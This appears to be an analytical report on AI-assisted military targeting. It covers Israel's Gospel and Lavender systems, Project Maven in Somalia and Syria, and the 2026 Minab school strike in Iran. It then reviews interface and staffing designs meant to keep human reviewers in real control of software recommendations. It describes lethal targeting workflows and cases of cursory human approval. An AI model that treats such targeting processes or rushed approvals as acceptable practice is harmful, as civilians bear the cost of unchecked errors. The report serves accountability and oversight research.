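Supporters of these tools argue that faster analysis leaves people more time for judgement. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, said AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". The argument is sound in principle, because if software cuts the preparation of a target from 50 minutes to 10, staff can spend the 40 minutes saved finding out who has been going in and out of the building.

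An armed force would also have enough people to review targets thoroughly. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day would take 42 reviewers at a time, or about 125 people on eight-hour shifts. Even if the staff savings were much smaller than in the exercises where about 20 people did the work of 2,000, the force could reassign 125 of the people it saved to reviewing targets.

There is little public evidence that the US military has done this. The published figures from Iran include targets struck and hours saved, but not the minutes a reviewer spent on each target or the share of targets that reviewers rejected. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, worries that the software recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", according to Fortune (2026). In Klare's article, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that people may rely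 too much on the system and not double-check it. Neither of them measured how long reviewers took.

The US military spent more than a decade building offices and procedures to avoid civilian casualties, but the Trump administration has "almost totally dismantled" them, according to an article from Newcastle University (2026). If that is right, the military sped up its search for targets while cutting back the staff best placed to question those targets.

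In the experiments, too, people mostly used the saved time to do more. Ohlund welcomed the DASH 2 results because commanders could "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". In MASH, Sochia's team went from completing one task in about an hour to completing five or six, at roughly ten minutes each. They could instead have spent ten extra minutes checking each task and still completed three in that time.

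## What happened when AI-aided targeting was used in Gaza, Somalia and Iran?

Published data from the Iran war doesn't include how long reviewers spent on each target. For the war in Gaza, one Israeli intelligence officer put the time at about 20 seconds.

### Gospel and Lavender

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software to propose targets in Gaza much faster than its analysts could find them. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings that militants may be using, and another, Lavender, rates people. Much of what outsiders know about both comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

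Abraham (2023), in *'A mass assassination factory'*, quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, as saying that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 war, he said, targeting software produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. His remark does not make clear whether people rejected the other half or did not get to them.

In April 2024, Abraham published *'Lavender'*, based on the accounts of six intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned which habits known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad shared, such as changing phones often, then scored nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a cut-off became possible targets, and at its longest the list had about 37,000 names.

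About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names on Lavender's list by hand and found roughly 90 per cent correct. The officers said the military then let them act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

That check could catch only some of the errors. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives or people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. An officer listening for a man's voice would notice if the phone had passed to a woman, but would approve the strike if it had passed to the militant's brother. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong.

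The true number could be higher or lower, because the length of the list depended on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off adds people who fit the pattern less well, so a sample that was 90 per cent correct at one cut-off is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home, which was easier to find than a fighter in the field. Officers told Abraham that hours could pass between the alert and the strike, and that some strikes killed a family after the man had left. Even if the list had identified him correctly, those strikes missed him because nobody checked that he was still there before the attack.

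The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The denial and the testimony are partly about different things. The military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did, so an army could require an independent examination and still have officers who spent 20 seconds on it. The military's description of the software is harder to reconcile with other evidence. That same month, the Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find people who resembled known members of a group. But the figures for review time and error rate come from a few anonymous officers, and outsiders have no records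 to check them against.

In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues found that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Under such a limit, one wrong name on a target list could lead to the deaths of many other people too.

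*As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, 2025) describes an error that an intelligence officer caught by examining the evidence. The only evidence against a large group of people was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed about 1,000 pupils sitting exams. An officer with only a name and 20 seconds would have had little chance to check this.

### Somalia before and after Maven

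Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in wars, used its own counts to look for an effect of AI on civilian deaths. The Intercept published the results in November in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Shabibi compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' own version of the study, Project Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used, in December 2017.

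The first three rows below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row is the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
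| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 occurred because the average strike killed more civilians than before.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce that gap.

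Shabibi also names other changes that could have raised the toll. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. These changes would probably have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without AI.

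It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses when it is used. The number may be small, since operators soon disconnected the first models deployed in Somalia. Katrina Manson reports that the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and difficult conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

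The study therefore can't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi accepts that firm conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible". A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could probably run that comparison with its own records.

The figures are more useful as evidence against the claim that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". There is no sign of this protection in the Somali figures, although the looser rules could have hidden it by raising deaths more than the software reduced them.

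### A vehicle near Barisha

A strike in Syria shows more clearly how a detection can lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

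Shabibi identifies the people in the vehicle as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to validate the target by judging quickly, during a raid, whether the people inside were a threat. Without the detection, he might not have known there was anything to attack.

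US Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had also helped identify the targets of US strikes on Iraq in February 2024. Airwars calls this the first public statement of its kind about individual strikes. Up to three civilians reportedly died, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. This does not mean the software chose a wrong target, because a strike on a correct target can also kill people nearby.

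### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, roughly an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The provincial governor put the time of the strike at about 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to Just Security, which says the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. Investigators found that a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door was from the same date, and experts said fragments shown in photographs were consistent with the missile. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that President Trump suggested Iran might also have Tomahawks, but that no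 US official has offered evidence for this.

Reuters also found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* says a health clinic was among the damaged buildings. This pattern suggests that the missiles hit the buildings planners had chosen, in a precise attack on the whole complex, and that the mistake was in the target list.

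Counts of the dead vary. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) give the lowest totals. The second is a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the count of a United Nations mission, which also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

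| Source | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | More than 150 | Not given |
| Erfan | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157 | Not given |
| NPR | About 165 | "Many" of the dead were schoolgirls |
| Klare | More than 170 | Most of the dead |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | Scores |

### How a school stayed in a target database

The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, and it gained new walls and its own entrance. Officials told the newspaper that the building had not always been a school, but it is less clear when it became one.

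The official US target database still listed the building as a military site. According to Just Security, the main finding of a preliminary military inquiry was that outdated coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, caused a targeting error.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says at least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry.

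The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. A congressional watchdog pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

The Decoder also reports that planners used seven-year-old images of the site. An image from 2019 would have shown the fence, so the age of the images alone doesn't explain the error. To see that the building had been cut off from the base, a reviewer would have had to compare that image with an older one, and then ask why the change was made. Someone with only the database entry and one image would see a walled building beside a naval base, much as the entry described it.

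The school was easy to find by other means. Reuters found that it had a website and had been online for years. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. The Pentagon declined to comment on the school's online presence.

### Warnings and missed checks

Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this directly contributed to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the officials as senior. If the sources are right, the military knew before the attack that some of its target records were unreliable. This is more serious than one lost note, because a general warning about old records gives commanders a reason to recheck all of them, even if nobody has noticed a particular school.

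There were at least three points at which staff could have rechecked the building:

- US targeting rules include an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check whether the information behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.
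- In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers normally look over planned targets again, according to Albergotti.
- If those reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. Nobody has established whether they did so here.

The last check depends on the one before it. The software could probably have found the new walls, but someone had to be suspicious enough to ask for the comparison. A reviewer has no reason to be suspicious of a building that matches its record.

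The Pentagon had also cut the staff assigned to look for civilians. A programme that began in 2022 called for planners to map in real time where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, months before the war. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, though they were referring to US operations in general, not to Minab.

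*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. In an eight-hour day, ten people could spend just under five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could spend 29 seconds. Staff could have examined many of the prepared targets before the war, but one person would still get through only a tenth as many as ten.

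The shortage of targeting specialists began before these cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Was AI to blame?

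In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people for the strike. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, on a list that people had built over decades and military lawyers had examined, whereas AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Klare quotes officials who took the same view that month, calling the strike "human error in wartime".

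In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. In Erfan's summary, the officials named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than this, because AI is only one of the four causes the officials named and the Pentagon has published no finding. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

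"Recommended" could mean that Maven's image recognition found the building and labelled it military, or that Maven ranked an existing database entry for attack. The second reading fits the other evidence much better, because the site was already in the database. It also makes the two accounts largely compatible. On that reading, people created the wrong record and failed to correct it, software then put the site forward, and other people approved the strike without checking how old the record was.

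People still dispute whether the school would have survived if Central Command had planned the attack without Maven. There are good reasons to think it would not. The United States would surely have attacked a Revolutionary Guard naval base early in the war with or without AI, and the record had been wrong for years. Old records had also caused trouble in Syria in the mid-2010s, before Maven existed in its present form, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

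The main argument on the other side is that using AI reduced the time and attention people gave each site. Erfan writes that the command relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. An analyst who spends an hour on a site might look at a recent picture, see children in the yard or search for the address online. Without such software, the command might also have planned fewer strikes for the first day, leaving more time for each. There is some support for this argument in a preliminary Central Command assessment, cited by Klare, that the site went onto an AI-generated list "without adequate human supervision".

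Both accounts may be biased, because officers who approved the strike have a reason to blame the software, and people who build or promote it have a reason to blame staff. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more, since they took part in the review and spoke months later. The outdated record is the cause best supported by public evidence, and over-reliance on AI is a plausible but unproven contributor.

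Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare images and search the internet. That is true of software instructed to do so, but software that ranks targets from a database will repeat the database's errors, however capable it is.

Claude's role is even less certain. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this is close to the total number US forces struck, and other reports say Claude did not recommend targets directly. None of the accounts says that Claude proposed the school as a target.

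### Changes to Maven and to target review

After the strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office that runs Maven to make dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also receive more publicly available information about civilian activity near targets, and Central Command has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before authorising a strike.

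These changes address the right problem. In Minab, nobody would compare the images unless a reviewer became suspicious, but software can compare them for every target. Suppose 13 of a campaign's 13,000 target records are outdated. If the software flags 90 per cent of the outdated records and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will produce about 660 flags, of which about 12 are correct. At ten minutes each, people could check the flagged records in 110 hours, compared with almost 2,200 hours for all 13,000.

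In this example, one outdated record still gets through. Reviewers may also become careless, because about 54 of every 55 flags are false alarms.

The error rates in the example are invented. Published accuracy figures for Maven measure how well it recognises objects such as tanks, which is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school. According to Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it identified less than 30 per cent correctly. Today's models may be much better.

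Maven also cannot correct the official database. If an analyst sees a flag in Maven and removes the building from one day's plan, the old entry stays in the database unless someone changes it separately, and the next planner may find it. The analyst's 2019 note failed for the same reason. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could lead to another such strike.

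The Pentagon is also using AI for civilian protection. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. An assistant can help one person read more reports, but it is a poor substitute for colleagues who might notice different things or object to a strike.

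### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so Congress heard a general critique of military AI but no testimony from the people who planned the Minab strike or built the software.

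### What the unpublished inquiry leaves unknown

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

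Without the report, outsiders do not know who approved the target, how long that person looked at it or what was on the screen. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since that is US practice, but the decision could have taken five seconds or an hour.

It is also unclear who bypassed the warnings about old intelligence and what reason they gave. If commanders decided that rechecking would take too long, the pace of the campaign contributed to the deaths, with or without AI. If they assumed that Maven had already checked the records, over-reliance on software contributed to the deaths.

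The investigators may be able to tell from the tags on Maven's data whether the school reached the strike list from the old database or from a new detection.

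## Which design choices help people stay in control?

The tags on Maven's data may help investigators trace a mistake, but an officer approving a strike needs the same information before she decides. Designers can show it to her, and can also change the order in which she sees information, how many decisions she handles, and how long she has to reverse one. Researchers have tested several of these changes, mostly on civilians or in simulators, and nearly all of the changes require extra time or effort.

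### Showing how old the evidence is

Pilots of light aircraft can see weather radar images in the cockpit, each labelled with its age. According to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots*, that age counts from when a computer assembled the image, which is always later than when the radars observed the weather. In one crash that killed a pilot and four passengers, the last three images should have displayed an age of one minute, but AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that the weather they showed was six, seven and almost eight minutes old.

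A target record can mislead in the same way. Staff reviewed the Minab school's entry several times after 2019 without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date would have looked reassuring. It is more useful to show when someone last saw evidence of what the building was used for.

Warnings about old data do not always work. US safety investigators published one in 2012, but in March 2020 a pilot in Georgia relied on an outdated display and flew into a storm, and he and both passengers died. Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* says the image could have been ten minutes old or more. The storms were moving at 25 knots, fast enough to travel nearly 8 km in that time, and the gap he was aiming for wasn't there. The article also cites US research in which sharper radar images were likely to encourage pilots to continue, expecting to fly between storms. A sharp but old photograph of a depot might be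 too convincing for the same reason.

Designers can also show how confident the software is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. The half who saw the software's current confidence throughout had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice than the half who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. The task was a civilian one. The method also depends on the software's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong, but software trained without images of drilling rigs may label one a missile launcher with high confidence.

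The way an aid words its information also affects how much harm its errors do. In another icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew with no aid, with a display of the aircraft's condition, or with a display of what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. Pilots did worse with wrong information than with no aid, especially when it came as an instruction. For a targeting screen, this favours a description such as "long vehicle with a tube or mast" over a label such as "missile launcher".

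The evidence for displaying the source of information is weaker. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 civilian pilots described what they did when cockpit information conflicted. Most said they trusted certified systems, for reasons that included how recent the information was and knowing its source. But these were questionnaire answers, and people don't always do what they report.

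### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think when they make a decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggestions.

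Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. With the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table combines the three forcing designs, whose results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Explained AI | Explained AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
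| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's errors, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67 per cent with forcing. They seem to have caught more bad advice partly by rejecting more good advice. That could be a reasonable trade where a wrongful strike is worse than a missed launcher, but a poor one for a crew facing incoming missiles.

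Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An armed force that chooses its software based on user preference may therefore choose the wrong version. Too much friction can also add mental load and worsen performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

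Another civilian experiment supports showing the evidence before the machine's view. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often did not change their opinion at all.

Making a judgement before seeing the software's answer is not enough by itself. Participants in the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first, and random advice still made them less accurate. They could compare the advice only with a fading memory of the image, so an approval screen should keep the video in view when the software's answer appears. Somewhat reassuringly, participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy.

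### Second checks and hourly limits

The pilot in Georgia had a second source of information, an air traffic controller with a separate radar picture. When the pilot said he had a gap he could fly through, the controller accepted his plan but warned that he would enter moderate rain in about a mile. The pilot flew on. A second check on a target therefore needs a rule for what happens when the sources disagree, such as holding the strike until somebody has explained the difference.

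Rechecking 1,000 targets from fresh sources, without knowing the first verdict, takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Rechecking only the 200 that have old records, or on which the first reviewer and the software disagreed, takes 50 hours. The other 800 then get only one review, so errors in them are more likely to be missed.

An hourly limit on decisions would give people enough time to check each one. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. In a simulation closer to military work, Cummings and colleagues varied how often software proposed new plans to a person supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Rapid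 replanning could overload the operator and make the whole system perform worse, according to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*.

Neither study tested a limit on approvals, and there seems to be no published trial of one. A commander could start with an estimate:

decisions per hour = 60 minutes × share of time spent working ÷ minutes per decision

If a proper check takes 10 minutes and reviewers should be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the limit for each reviewer is about four reviews an hour (60 × 0.7 ÷ 10). Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 11 reviewers on duty at a time, or 33 people working eight-hour shifts. The limit should count refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise a headquarters could send a reviewer 40 proposals an hour and still keep to a limit of four approvals.

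A limit would endanger a crew defending itself against missiles, which is why limits set before launch matter so much in that situation. For planned strikes, a limit would mainly require extra staff or slow the campaign.

### Stopping a strike in time

A stop control is useful only if there is enough time left to notice a problem, decide to stop and carry out the order. Suppose a missile flies for 60 seconds and can receive an abort order until five seconds before impact. An officer watching the video needs 15 seconds to notice that a bus has arrived at the target, 10 to decide and 5 to reach the control, and her order takes another 5 seconds to reach the missile. The total is 35 seconds, so she can save the passengers only if the bus arrives in the first 20 seconds of the flight.

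A screen could show her that deadline, much as the Navy's prototype decision aid showed how long each response would remain useful. An alert when people appear in the image could save her perhaps 10 seconds, but it would also produce false alarms. If the missile is faster, or accepts no orders after launch, nothing on the screen will help, and the last realistic chance to stop the attack is before firing.

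Designers also have to decide what happens after someone lifts a stop. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an order meant only to prepare the launchers allowed a battery in automatic mode to fire. A safer control would still require a separate order to shoot after the stop is lifted. That extra step takes time, which could be fatal if the incoming missile is real. Few tests of stop controls for weapons have been published, so designers rely mostly on reasoning and accident reports.

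### Rebuilding one approval screen

Suppose the officer reviewing the drilling rig sees on her screen a still photograph, a yellow box and the label "missile launcher, 92%". The lines "inside missile depot" and "no-strike search: clear" appear below, along with a proposed bomb and a large green button. She could approve the strike in five seconds.

A better screen could work like this:

1. She first sees recent video and a wide view of the compound, without the label or the proposed weapon. She enters what she thinks the vehicle is and how sure she is. She writes "lorry with a tube or mast, 50 per cent".
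2. The software's label appears beside her answer, and the video stays in view. She marks which features the software relied on, to confirm that she has read its explanation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this sequence in an experiment, with a first prediction, advice with a reading check, and a final prediction.
3. Every statement has a source and a date. "Inside missile depot" becomes "database entry, military use last observed eight years ago". "No-strike search: clear" becomes "no entry found", since the list may simply be incomplete.
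4. The screen groups statements that depend on the same source. The label, the priority and the legal opinion appear together under the old depot entry, not as separate reasons to strike.
5. Because the entry is old, a second reviewer receives recent pictures of who goes in and out, but not the first officer's answer. He sees workers loading drill pipes.
6. The officer can approve, refuse or ask for more information, and gives a short reason whichever she chooses. An approval would expire after ten minutes, and a clock would show how long she could still stop the strike.

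The date and the second reviewer help most here. Having the officer judge first would probably not have saved the drilling company, because the vehicle does look like a launcher. But it helps because she already has a doubt of her own when she reads the date.

The new screen might take her ten minutes, plus the second reviewer's time, and a real launcher could leave before they finish. Commanders could allow a shorter review when staff have just watched a vehicle fire a rocket from an empty road. They would have to define that exception narrowly, or busy staff would start using it routinely.

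An officer in a hurry could also defeat the design by entering "unknown, 50 per cent" every time to see the software's answer sooner.

### Calling plays instead of steering

A pilot with several wingmen can't work through a screen like that for every manoeuvre. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people delegate to machines as a team captain does, by calling a named "play" and adjusting it. Their paper *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* argues that the person and the software need a shared model of how each task divides into smaller ones. If a pilot calls "inspect compound" expecting the drone to stay 5 km away, but the software's version includes flying overhead, she has given an order she didn't intend.

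The combat air patrol that F-22 pilots order by tablet is a simple play. IMPACT, a US Air Force control station for air, ground and sea vehicles, does more of the planning. In an example from *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022), an operator calls a play to watch a building from the air, and software recommends a vehicle, taking into account its travel time and fuel use.

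In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people supervised up to eight robots. People did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, though this slightly increased their workload. Flexible interfaces helped them supervise four robots but not eight. A pilot with eight wingmen may have no attention left to choose between ways of commanding them.

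### Software that takes on more work

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the software does as the task goes on. It can take over a job when a person is overloaded. It can also hand work back to someone whose attention has drifted, as *Adaptive automation* describes for driving.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle in five-minute missions while answering radio messages and watching a map for icons that moved. Halfway through some missions, software took over identifying the drone's targets. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements by then.

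| Second half of the mission | Map changes noticed | Workload rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 22.6% | 42.5 |
| Automation always switched on | 42.9% | 32.5 |
| Automation switched on if needed | 57.8% | 23.8 |

The workload ratings cover each mission as a whole. The gain from automation is large, but adapting to the individual can hardly explain the apparent 15-point advantage of adaptive automation. Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the software switched on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the non-adaptive automated missions. The two groups of missions were therefore almost identical. The experiment is good evidence that automating one task frees attention for another, but weak evidence that the software should choose when to take over.

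Letting the software choose can also make the automation unpredictable. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) warn in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* that this may outweigh the benefit if the automation changes without the user's approval or knowledge. A pilot who believes she is still identifying targets herself could leave one unchecked. Freedy and colleagues prefer to let the operator decide when to hand over work, but an overloaded pilot may be too busy to notice that she needs help.

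### The people around the screen

Tired reviewers may not notice that their performance is getting worse. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people looked for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. When tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. Commanders should therefore give less weight to a reviewer's confidence at the end of a night shift, and they have a good reason to keep shifts short.

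Training with planted errors could counter complacency. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a reviewer handles 32 per shift, she sees a wrong one about once every six shifts. One planted error per shift would give her regular practice and immediate feedback. The idea is based on evidence that people check less when errors are rare, but there is little direct evidence that such training works on targeting staff. Too many planted errors could also teach reviewers to reject good recommendations. Trainers should keep false targets out of live systems, because one that slipped through could lead to a real strike.

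Reviewers also need to know what kinds of mistakes the software makes. Participants in a study by Faas and colleagues felt better about their work when they used the AI's known weaknesses to look for errors instead of rechecking everything. They also wanted to compare notes with other reviewers. Comparing notes would help a targeting staff spot patterns, as long as reviewers give their separate verdicts before they talk.

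Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, a former F-16 pilot, says pilots should help develop wingmen from the start. She argues that teamwork with people will matter more to the drones' success than their weapons and sensors (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). This is an expert's judgement and not a trial result, but pilots are well placed to notice that an order is ambiguous or a button is hard to reach in a turn. The meals experiment is a reason to measure pilots' errors as well as ask them what they like.

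Logs can show how people use the screen. A log that records the officer's first answer, the software's answer and her final answer can show whether she ever changes her mind, and whether she opened the video before doing so. It would also show the habit of entering "unknown, 50 per cent". But if commanders use logs mainly to punish, reviewers will learn to make their records look good.

After each strike, reviewers should check whether the target was what staff believed it was, as well as whether the weapon destroyed it. Otherwise the strike on the drilling company would count as a success. Reviewers should examine a random sample of strikes, because relying on complaints would miss errors that nobody survives to report. They should also send corrections to the official database.

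### Testing with planted errors

An armed force can test these design choices before it fields a system, by planting errors in a realistic stream of recommendations and counting how many the crews catch. Parasuraman and colleagues ran a small version of such a test in a preliminary experiment. The 16 participants knew that icons on the map might move. They noticed 35 per cent of the moves while busy with the drone, but only 13 per cent when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment as the move. A good test should therefore plant some errors when something else is distracting the crew.

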